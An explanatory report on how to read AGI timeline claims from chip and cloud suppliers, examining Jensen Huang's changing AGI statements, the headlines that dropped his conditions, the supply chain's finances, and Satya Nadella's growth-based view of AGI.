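# AGI timeline claims by chip and cloud suppliers: how to read, check and weigh them

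## Who sells computing to AI developers, and what an AGI forecast is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and forecasters differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify. Some forecasters work for companies that train AI models. Others run companies that sell those developers chips, chip manufacturing, memory and rented computing, and that need AI spending to continue. The best-known forecast from a supplier is the five-year one that Jensen Huang made when he was chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*), and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive.

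Executives at chip and cloud suppliers see AI developers' orders before outsiders do, so they know a good deal about what those developers plan to build. Because their companies sell to these developers, they also gain when customers and investors expect AGI soon.

### From a user's payment to a chip factory

Money enters the chain from users and investors. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, opened its accounts in October 2026 ahead of a share listing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that businesses that pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of the year. Kress, Nvidia's CFO, estimated that venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that roughly 70% of such funding goes on compute, the industry's word for computing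 power (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Kress offered the estimate to rebut talk of an AI bubble, and Nvidia is a seller in the market being estimated.

The model developer spends much of this money on computing. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), or about 48 cents for every dollar of revenue. Most of Anthropic's capacity comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also has deals with Nscale and Lambda, which are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. And it has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the Nvidia chips that provide it.

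A cloud company has to fill its data centres with hardware. Microsoft's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) was $45.2 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026. About three-quarters went on shorter-lived assets, chiefly processors, and the total included higher memory and storage costs, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. The most important processors for AI are GPUs, which were first developed for computer graphics and can do very many calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres, and AMD sells competing ones. Google has its own AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Broadcom helps companies turn custom designs like these into working products. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, partly to avoid depending on any one seller.

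Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is almost always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had revenue of $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of that revenue, and TSMC's chairman said that almost every AI company works with the firm (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory beside them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

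Companies in the supply chain get very unequal shares of the money. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 74.8% in its latest quarter. TSMC, the memory makers and the firms that assemble the finished systems therefore divide at most about 25 cents of each dollar of Nvidia's revenue. TSMC's own gross margin was 66.4%.

The same dollar can count as revenue for Anthropic, then for Amazon, then for Nvidia, then for TSMC, so adding up the companies' sales overstates what users and investors paid. Suppliers also often spend money well before their customers pay them. A cloud company buys its chips first and earns the cost back in rent over several years, while TSMC has to start building a factory years before anyone orders chips from it. Forecasts matter so much in this industry because each company spends on a guess about demand from its customers and from the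 users they serve.

### Suppliers, model developers and mixed companies

Here, "supplier" means a company that sells chips, chip manufacturing, memory or rented computing to those who build and run AI. Suppliers include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, the three memory makers, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda. Nvidia also releases some AI models, but about 93% of its revenue comes from data-centre products, so it makes sense to read its executives' statements as those of a supplier.

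A model developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has started to lease data-centre capacity more directly, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, and expects these leases to provide a growing share of its computing. It still counts as a developer because it wants the capacity for its own models and does not rent it out. Meta, which trains its own models and spends on data centres at a hyperscaler's scale, also counts as a developer.

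Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX are mixed companies, which both sell computing and develop AI models. Google trains the Gemini models and rents out TPUs. It has also begun to place TPU systems in customers' own data centres (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*), which puts it in more direct competition with Nvidia. Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, according to 鲍 (2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Amazon's latest results (2026) list models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and others that customers can run through its cloud, so it earns money from developers whose models compete with its own. Microsoft trains the MAI family of models and holds a stake in OpenAI large enough that Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results give profit both with and without it. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic, while its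 AI business, SpaceXAI, develops the Grok models.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" over its own. Microsoft has had trouble bringing capacity online fast enough and has had to balance its partners' needs against those of its own models, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. When an executive of such a company forecasts AGI, it is often hard to tell whether they are speaking as a seller of computing, a developer with a model to promote, or a shareholder in another company's model.

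### The size of the business

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, slightly more than double that of a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. Operating income, the profit before interest and tax, was $77.5 billion. In the previous quarter, hyperscalers (a group in which Nvidia includes Meta) bought $49 billion of the $89 billion in data-centre sales. Neoclouds, industrial companies, other businesses and governments building national AI capacity bought the rest.

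The three largest cloud providers reported results for the quarter to 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives the dollar revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) gives the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Google's parent.

| Company | Cloud revenue in the quarter | Growth on a year earlier | Capital expenditure of the whole company | Sources |
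|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $75.9 billion | Amazon; 鲍 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $45.2 billion | Xinhua; Herrera |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | $30.7 billion | 103% | over $51 billion | Haranas; D'Innocenzio |

Each parent company spent more on long-lived assets in three months than its cloud business took in, though the two columns are only roughly comparable. Amazon's capital expenditure pays for robots and satellites as well as data centres, and Google Cloud's revenue includes sales of TPU systems as well as rent. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion. Together with Alphabet and Meta, they should pass $700 billion.

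Cloud suppliers are spending against a backlog, which is contracted revenue for services they have not yet delivered. AWS put its backlog at $578 billion. Microsoft reported $677 billion for its whole commercial business, which includes office software as well as computing. A single contract can run for years. Anthropic, for example, has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

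### The parts of an AGI forecast

A complete AGI forecast includes a definition of AGI, a date, and the probability that AGI will arrive by that date. Public forecasts often include only the date.

"AGI within five years" is a forecast of that kind, and it has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies D. Three executives could use those words and mean different things. One might mean a system that passes every written professional exam, another a system that can do any job a person does at a computer, at no greater cost, and the third a system that outdoes the best living scientist in every field. They would appear to agree, but the same AI system could prove one of them right and the other two wrong. The exam definition has the advantage of being testable, meaning that it names an observable result, but it may also be much the easiest to satisfy.

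If any system able to do all computer-based jobs could also pass the exams, then AGI defined as doing the jobs can't be more likely by a given date than AGI defined as passing the exams. A forecaster who gives the exams a 90% chance by 2029 can give the jobs at most 90%, but could consistently give them only 10%. Listeners are mistaken when they treat a confident forecast about the exams as a confident forecast about the jobs.

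The date in a forecast such as "within five years" depends on when the speaker said it. Someone who said it in 2024 was predicting AGI by 2029. If the same person says it again in 2026, the deadline moves to 2031, and if they repeat it every year, the deadline never arrives. A reader can account for this by converting the phrase into a calendar year and keeping that year on record when the speaker repeats the phrase.

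Readers usually have to infer a forecaster's confidence from the verb. "We will have AGI by 2030" is a strong claim, but no later event can refute "We could have AGI by 2030", which is compatible even with AGI not arriving this century. A single forecast is hard to judge even when it includes a probability, because something with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Judging whether one person's "70%" is reliable takes a series of such forecasts from that person.

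### Forecasts of demand

Suppliers seldom forecast AGI as part of their ordinary business, but they regularly forecast demand for computing. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in its next quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). Anyone will be able to check this forecast because it gives a quantity, a date about three months away and a margin of error ($126.1 billion to $133.9 billion). Nvidia's forecast for the quarter before was $105.8 billion to $110.1 billion, and actual revenue beat the top of that range by more than 5%. TSMC's sales in dollars also exceeded the top of its forecast range.

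Demand forecasts get vaguer the further ahead they look. In November 2026 Nvidia raised its expected growth for the fiscal year to January 2028 from 70% to about 75%. A year earlier its executives had spoken of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in annual industry-wide spending on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. AWS's revenue is currently running at $184 billion a year, so reaching $1 trillion would take annual growth of about 40% over five years or about 18% over ten.

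None of these statements mentions or implies AGI. Demand for computing can double because companies pay for help with programming and accounting, and AI can do that work profitably without matching people at every kind of work. AGI would not necessarily raise demand, either. It might cause an enormous rise, or it might arrive together with methods that need far fewer chips for the same work. Jassy has also called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, but that expresses enthusiasm about a market and gives no definition of AGI or date for it, so it is not an AGI forecast.

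Some customers order chips because they expect AGI. If a supplier then cites its full order book as a sign that AGI is near, it is using the customers' belief as evidence for that same belief. The orders do show that well-informed people are willing to bet large sums, though the supplier sometimes provides part of the money. But they are not independent evidence of what AI can do.

### Questions to ask of a claim

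The first things to check are exactly what the speaker said, when they said it, and what they meant by "AGI". The next are who gains if people believe the claim, and whether the speaker's company would have lost money had the speaker said the opposite. A reader can then check whether the company spends, signs contracts and keeps its accounts as one would expect if it believed the forecast, and compare what AI has done since with the speaker's own definition, not a harder or easier one that came later. A reader needs these answers to decide how far the claim should move an estimate that rests on other evidence.

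## Establishing what Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang made at least six public statements about AGI between November 2023 and September 2026. In 2023 and 2024 he predicted that within five years AI would do well on tests written for people. In 2026 he said that AGI already existed, first by a definition an interviewer proposed, then "for many tasks", and finally without any definition. Most people encountered these statements through headlines, several of which misreport them.

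### Getting from a headline to the record

The best source for what an executive claimed is the most complete record of the occasion, usually a video or transcript or, for a social media post, the post itself. News articles are the next best source, especially those that quote whole sentences. The reader can then note the date, the setting, the question asked, the definition of AGI and who proposed it, and any hedge.

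Huang said "I think it's now" on a podcast in March 2026, but that answer means little without the question he was asked. Hedges are also easy to miss because speakers often add them later. In that same conversation, Huang made his most important qualification within two minutes of the claim that made the news, and many reports left it out.

### Tests and a five-year deadline

At The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 29 November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Huang whether he expected AGI in the next ten years. According to Business Insider, Huang answered that "depending on how you define it, I think the answer is yes". He proposed defining AGI as software that could take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and get results "fairly competitive to a normal human", and he expected AI to manage this within five years.

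The published versions of Huang's sentence differ by a word. Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats* has "you can see AIs that can achieve those tests", while Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years* has "you'll see". The second version is a firmer prediction, and only a recording could settle which is right. The Hermiston Herald article also quotes Huang as saying of the AI of the day, "We can't reason yet", and replying "We'll see" when asked when it would be able to. His willingness to put a date on AGI, as he had defined it, but not on reasoning helps to show how modest his definition was.

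Three months later, on 1 March 2024, Huang took questions from the economist John Shoven at a Stanford University economics conference hosted by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, he was asked how long it would take to create computers that can think like humans. He said the answer depended largely on how one defined the goal. He then imagined giving an AI every test anyone in the computer industry could think of, and said, "I'm guessing in five years' time, we'll do well on every single one." AI could already pass bar exams but still struggled with specialised medical exams, such as gastroenterology.

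Huang also said that by other definitions AGI could be much further away, because scientists disagree about how to describe the workings of the human mind and engineers need a defined goal. This argument includes no estimate of how hard the goal would be to reach once people had agreed on it. SIEPR's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, the host's own account, confirms the distinction. It reports that Huang was not sure AI would be able to mimic the human mind, and that he said "you need to know what the definition of success is". But it also says he predicted that AI "will be able to pass every test a human takes", which is firmer than a guess that AI would "do well".

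When asked at Stanford how many more chip factories the AI industry would need, Huang said it would need more, but that better chips and algorithms would limit the number. He did not present AGI as a reason to buy more chips.

Huang returned to the subject later that month when he met the press at GTC, Nvidia's annual developer conference. According to Fudzilla, he believed AI would reach AGI within five years "if we specified AGI to be something particular, a set of tests", on which software could do very well "or maybe eight per cent better than most people". He contrasted AGI with the start of the New Year and arrival at the convention centre, which both have a sign that everyone recognises. Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable* lists the kinds of test he had in mind: maths, reading comprehension, logic, economics, pre-medical and bar exams, and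 the standardised admissions tests for American universities and business schools.

These definitions all rely on tests but set different standards. At DealBook an AI had to be roughly as good as a normal person on many tests. At Stanford it had to do well on every test imaginable. At GTC it had to beat most people on an agreed set. The "eight per cent" can't have been meant as an exact standard, because on a test where most people score 95 out of 100, a score eight per cent better would be 102.6. The deadline also moved slightly, from November 2028, five years after the DealBook interview, to March 2029, five years after the other two occasions.

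### How headline writers lost the condition

Huang's five-year forecasts in this period all depended on a particular definition of AGI. Several outlets left out that condition. The Hermiston Herald's headline quoted Huang as saying that AGI "will be here in 5 years", and Business Insider's summary of the same interview said that AGI "will be reached in five years". After GTC, Digital Watch reported that "AGI is 5 years away".

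The headline of Basheer (2024), *'AGI Will be a Reality by 2029' Says Nvidia's CEO*, converts "within five years" into a calendar year and presents the prediction as an unconditional quotation. In fuller accounts of the event, Huang set a condition. The article also places the remarks in Huang's keynote speech, but Digital Watch and TechSpot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence will* both place them in his conversation with the press, where he was answering questions rather than delivering a prepared text. The phrase "some form of" in TechSpot's title partly reflects the condition.

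The Stanford talk offers the best comparison because several outlets worked from the same Reuters report. TechCentral's headline was "Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests within five years", which is close to what Huang said and doesn't mention AGI. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI could pass most human tests* also kept the tests in its headline, though Huang had said "every", not "most", and added below it that AI tools may make AGI a reality in the next few years. ITC.ua opened by reporting that AGI could appear in five years, then added that it would be able to pass human tests.

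ITC.ua's version keeps nearly all the words of the original but changes the logic. Huang had used the tests to define AGI, so his forecast was only about tests. In the rewritten version, AGI will arrive in five years and passing tests will be only one of its abilities. A reader who thinks of AGI as a system that can do any job at a computer would conclude that Huang expected such a system by 2029, although he had said that AGI by other definitions could take much longer.

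Most of these articles give the condition further down. Leaving it out of the headline matters mainly because people repeat headlines. Someone who quotes "Nvidia's chief executive says AGI in five years" in a conversation or an investment pitch usually doesn't mention the tests.

### "I think we've achieved AGI"

The podcaster Lex Fridman released an interview with Huang on 23 March 2026, and Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* gives the whole exchange. Fridman first agreed with a point he attributed to Huang, that any AGI timeline depends on the definition. He then proposed a definition that he admitted was perhaps "ridiculous". AGI would be an AI system able to "essentially do your job", meaning it could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. The system would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them, and manage a team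 of humans and agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

"I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Fridman asked whether an AI system could run such a company. Huang said it was possible, adding, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He suggested that an agent might make a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and that the business might fold soon afterwards. He said many internet-boom companies had websites no more sophisticated than what an agent could now produce, and that he could not have predicted the success of any of those either.

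Huang's example meets the billion-dollar figure in Fridman's definition, since three billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in $1.5 billion. But Fridman had also asked for a company that an AI could grow and run, including finding customers and managing a team, while Huang described a lucky hit that soon disappears. Huang also said only that this could happen and gave no case in which it had. When Fridman joked that people would now expect to launch an agent and make a lot of money, Huang said that this was already happening. He mentioned people in China who set their agents to look for work, but earning some money that way is much less than building a billion-dollar company.

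Huang then qualified this: "Now, the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent." Fridman's definition had set two bars, doing Huang's job and building a billion-dollar company, and Nvidia was then worth more than $4 trillion. Huang counted the billion-dollar bar as met and gave current agents no chance of meeting the higher one. His estimate was about "those agents", the ones that existed in March 2026, and is not a forecast about later systems.

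Huang's next remarks, about jobs, also help to show what he meant by AGI. He expected Nvidia to employ more software engineers, because an engineer's purpose is to solve problems and writing code is only one of the tasks involved. Someone who believed that AI already matched people across a broad range of intellectual tasks could also expect employers to hire more engineers, but would need to explain why AI couldn't do the extra work. Huang's explanation was that the human part of the job, which includes finding new problems, evaluating results and working in a team, would remain. A fair summary of his claim is that the agents of early 2026 might be able to create a product that was briefly worth a billion dollars.

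The human-typed transcript is the best record of the conversation, but it comes with a warning about possible errors. In one error, Huang and Fridman discuss "Open-Claude" and what "a Claude" might build, which looks like a reference to Anthropic's Claude models. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the software as OpenClaw, an agent program that can run on models from several companies. So Huang was not singling out Anthropic's AI as AGI.

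Kahn gives Fridman's definition and both of Huang's hedges, and notes that few AI researchers would accept the definition, which is narrower than most. But the caption under the article's photograph quotes Huang as saying "AGI has already been achieved". Those words are not in the exchange, and the caption omits Huang's "I think".

Other coverage was less accurate. Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* said Huang was describing AI that could do his job and run "an entire multi-trillion-dollar company", a possibility he had given zero odds. Keegan's *Jensen Huang*, by contrast, hedged the claim in its headline, "We have achieved AGI now... sort of", and the short article explained that the company in question need not last.

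### What Huang told investors in August 2026

On 26 August 2026 Nvidia held a call with financial analysts about its latest results. The full corrected transcript, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), is on the company's investor site. It opens with the usual warning that statements about the future carry risks and that results may differ materially.

Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked Huang about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. Reitzes said that this was apparently going very well at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that OpenAI had said it could reach AGI by the end of the year. He asked whether demand would "inflect further" and how Huang saw these developments as a "demand catalyst".

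Reitzes had therefore supplied both the premise that AGI might be near and the word "inflect", by which he meant that growth would speed up again. Huang answered, "It's going to inflect further," and gave the spread of agents as the reason. Until recently, people had started most AI work by typing a prompt, but he believed that agents had overtaken people in the past month. He said Nvidia had about 40,000 employees and would eventually have 400,000 or 4 million agents running continuously, or 10 to 100 per employee. Earlier on the call, he had estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI directly.

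Huang's answer is a demand forecast that, like other suppliers' forecasts, does not depend on AGI. Its weak points are its assumptions about how many agents there will be, how much computing each will use, and how much customers will pay for the results.

He then turned to the two milestones Reitzes had raised. "In a lot of ways" AI was already recursive, he said, because an agent can finish a task, reflect on how to do it better, and update a file of written instructions for next time. He called this a loose and coarse-grained kind of self-improvement. Researchers who worry about or hope for recursive self-improvement usually mean something much stronger, in which AI designs more capable AI. Huang treated AGI similarly, saying that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI".

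That phrase is hard to interpret because the G in AGI stands for "general", and a system that matches people at many tasks may still fail at many others. Huang did not say which tasks he had in mind or how many remained. He then called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He said that what mattered for the industry was that AI was doing useful work, that the tokens it produced (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) were profitable, and that more computing would produce more of them.

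### The post of 6 September 2026

Eleven days later, when OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." Duprey (2026) reproduces the whole post in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*. In five short sentences, Huang noted that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, observed that it had taken four years to get from ChatGPT through OpenAI's o1 model to Astra, declared that AGI had arrived, congratulated OpenAI's team, and said that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next".

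This time Huang was not answering an interviewer's question, and he offered no definition, test or hedge. The headline of Revell (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, therefore left out no conditions. Two of the five sentences in Huang's statement were about Nvidia's hardware, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* made this commercial context its main point.

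TechSpot also reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called Astra's launch the start of the "AGI era" a few days earlier. Huang may have been repeating a customer's description of its own product in a message of congratulation, or he may just as well have reached the same view himself. The post doesn't show which, and he didn't name any ability of Astra's that had persuaded him.

The word "arrived" is also odd, because Huang had told Fridman in March, more than five months before Astra came out, that "we've achieved AGI". If AGI existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about in September. The two statements are consistent only if he used a more demanding definition the second time, or meant that AGI had been around for a while and Astra was a good occasion to mention it.

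### The six statements side by side

| Setting and date | Question | Definition of AGI | Date for AGI | Hedge | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DealBook Summit, 29 November 2023 | Will AGI come in the next ten years? | Huang's: results on many tests "fairly competitive" with a normal person's | By November 2028 | Depends on the definition; AI can't yet reason | Business Insider; Fox Business; Hermiston Herald |
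| Stanford economics conference, 1 March 2024 | How long until computers can think like humans? | Huang's: does well on every test imaginable | By March 2029 | "I'm guessing"; much later by other definitions | TechCentral; SIEPR |
| Press session at Nvidia's GTC, March 2024 | When will AGI arrive? (exact wording not reported) | Huang's: does very well, or better than most people, on an agreed set of tests | By March 2029 | Only if people first agree on the tests | Fudzilla; Digital Watch |
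| Lex Fridman's podcast, 23 March 2026 | How far off is an AI that can build a billion-dollar technology company? | Fridman's: starts, grows and runs such a company | Already achieved | "I think"; the company need not last; zero odds of agents building Nvidia | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Nvidia earnings call, 26 August 2026 | What would AGI and self-improving AI do to demand? | None | Already achieved "for many tasks" | "We could say"; such milestones are "kind of senseless" | NVIDIA |
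| Post on X, 6 September 2026 | None | None | "Has arrived" | None | Duprey |

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Both the definition and the date changed, so the dates alone don't show that Huang's timeline shortened by three years, from 2029 to 2026. To announce that his Stanford forecast had come true early, he would have had to say in March 2026 that AI now did well on every test. He was instead answering Fridman's question about companies.

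Meeting one standard doesn't mean meeting the other. An AI could do well on every exam and still be unable to find customers, and an agent that would fail a gastroenterology exam might make a silly app that becomes popular for a while. Huang's answer to Fridman therefore doesn't show whether he thought AI had met the standard he set at Stanford. The Stanford forecast remains a separate claim that runs until March 2029. Test results, rather than Huang's later remarks, would show whether AI has already fulfilled it.

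Huang also became less strict about defining AGI. In 2024 he told the Stanford audience that engineers could not aim at an undefined goal, and told reporters at GTC that people would have to agree on particular tests before anyone could say when AGI had arrived. In 2026 he accepted a definition that Fridman himself thought might be ridiculous, dismissed the milestones altogether in August, and used the term in September as if everyone knew what it meant. His wording became more confident over the same period, from "I'm guessing" to "I think" to "has arrived".

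AI improved enormously in those two and a half years, and on a charitable reading, Huang could reasonably have decided that it had met so many of the old standards that arguing over the exact line was a waste of time. "Kind of senseless at this point" fits that reading well. But his own remarks describe large gaps. In March 2026 he gave agents no chance of building Nvidia and expected to need more human engineers, and in August he limited his claim to "many tasks". The main event in AI that he cited between the August call and the September post was the release of GPT-6 Astra, and he did not explain how it might have closed those gaps.

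Huang's 2024 statements are more useful to quote than his later ones, even though he sounded less sure, because they include a definition of AGI that other people can apply and a date by which to apply it. The September post is the most emphatic of the six statements, but no result could count against it because Huang didn't say in it what an AI would have to do to be AGI.

### Huang's departure and Nvidia's position since

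Huang no longer speaks for Nvidia. The company said he resigned as CEO, president and board member in November 2026, effective immediately. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026).

The company gave no reason for Huang's resignation. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that he resigned days after the board said it would investigate his relationship with a tech executive. None of these accounts connects his departure with AGI or any of his forecasts, so it is no reason to trust his AGI statements more or less. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Harvey Jones, the new chair, said the board does not intend to bring Huang back as chief executive.

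Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, has not adopted Huang's claims in her main public statements. In her own remarks on the August call she did not mention AGI, though she called AI "one of the most important technologies in human history". Her statement on taking the job was about continuing Nvidia's work and serving its customers. After the next results came out on 17 November, Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) quoted her on the "explosive start" of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI system, and on the company's product plans. She told analysts on that day's call that it was "business as usual" and, as Wheatley notes, kept largely to the numbers.

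Kress has made forecasts about sales, but she has not said whether she agrees with Huang about AGI. Her silence is only weak evidence of what she believes, because people ask a finance chief about revenue and margins, and she had held that job at Nvidia for thirteen years. But it does make "Nvidia says AGI has arrived" a poor description of the company's current position.

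## Establishing what cloud leaders and other suppliers claimed

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has discussed AGI at length without forecasting when it will arrive. In early 2025 he dismissed companies' announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In November 2026 he called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the arrival of AGI seriously. The full exchanges show a smaller change in his views than these two phrases suggest. Amazon's Andy Jassy mostly forecasts demand for computing. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son has given dates for AGI and for AI far beyond it, and has moved those dates earlier.

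### Nadella's growth test

The "benchmark hacking" remark comes from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella goes on Dwarkesh Patel, dismisses AGI hype* (2025) dates to February 2025. Patel published the full transcript as *Satya Nadella*. Microsoft was earning $13 billion a year from AI, and at its current growth rate would earn about $130 billion in four years. Patel had asked what the company would do with so much machine intelligence, and whether it would need AGI to earn that much.

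Nadella answered that the first thing to look for was growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. He said that people were getting ahead of themselves "with all this AGI hype", and that anyone who compared AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect similar growth. He then said, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me." Benchmark hacking means raising the score on a standard set of test questions without gaining the ability the test is supposed to measure. He said "the real benchmark" was "the world growing at 10%."

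He objected to AI companies claiming the AGI label for themselves, and "us" included Microsoft. He did not say that AGI was impossible or far away.

Nadella also gave other numbers. Shortly before the 10% line he mentioned "10%, 7%", and then 5% after inflation for developed countries, which he said were growing at about 2% before inflation. The differences are large, since an economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, about 14 years at 5%, and a little over seven at 10%. He also didn't say how long the growth would have to last, which matters because a rebound from a recession can raise growth for a year without AI.

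Nadella's growth test has one big advantage over most definitions of AGI: government statisticians, rather than AI companies, would supply the result. Its main weakness is that it measures an effect of AI rather than what AI can do. Growth could stay low even if a system matched people at every intellectual task, because laws, habits and old software might keep most employers from using it. Growth could also rise because of AI that was very good at a few valuable tasks and poor at the rest. Nadella himself gave a reason to expect a delay when he told Patel that the "real issue" in deploying AI was getting companies to change how they work.

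Nadella named 10% economic growth as the mark to reach, but gave no date or probability for reaching it. Neither half of the podcast's own summary, that he "doesn't believe in AGI but does believe in 10% economic growth", is quite right. Patel pointed out that if such growth were possible within a couple of years, Microsoft should perhaps be spending $800 billion on computing instead of $80 billion. Nadella agreed with the logic but said that supply and demand had to match at some point, and that he watched revenue from the use of AI models to see whether earlier spending had paid off. He expected the industry to build too many data centres and prices to fall. His answer suggests that he thought 10% growth unlikely or distant, since otherwise he would have had more trouble rejecting Patel's case for spending more.

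He was much more definite about demand. He called AI workloads "manna from heaven" for companies that rent out computing, because one person can start an AI agent that starts many more programs. He said the world's need for infrastructure would grow exponentially. That forecast depends only on people finding agents useful, so a failure of his growth test would not disprove it.

### "Is AGI a thing?"

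Towards the end of the interview Patel asked Nadella whether AGI "is a thing" and defined it as something that automates all cognitive labour, "like anything anybody can do on a computer". This standard is much harder to meet than passing the exams Huang was talking about at the time.

Nadella objected that cognitive labour changes. He said AI might sort a person's email, but the person would then have a higher-level task, such as reviewing the three drafts that matter. Patel asked whether AI could ever do that second task. "It may," Nadella said, but he expected a third task to appear as soon as AI had mastered the second.

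The argument depends on people staying better than AI at each new task for long enough to be paid for it. If an AI could do anything anyone can do on a computer, it could presumably do the third task too, perhaps before any person had learned how. Patel made a similar point about horses, which are still better than cars on some terrain but no longer work in the streets by the million. Nadella replied that people have valued "cognitive labor", as we now understand it, for only about 200 years, and asked why powerful machines should take away people's ability to think and act. That may be a good reason not to despair about AGI, but it doesn't help much in judging whether or when AI will be able to do the work.

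A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, interprets Nadella's answers as a polite way of saying AGI will not come any time soon. His complaint about hype and his confidence that people will find new work fit that interpretation. But "it may" leaves the possibility open, and he gave no timescale. The transcript shows at most that he thought the question was badly posed and did not run his company on the assumption that the answer was yes.

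### Reliability, and a hope for the next 20 years

On 28 October 2025 Nadella spoke to the technology show TBPN at a conference held by GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers. The account in TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025) is a summary, so it is a better guide to his argument than to his wording. He reportedly said that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "AGI" had become "nonsensical" because people had redefined it so often. (The contract between their two companies had terms that depended on AGI, so its meaning was not just a matter of taste.)

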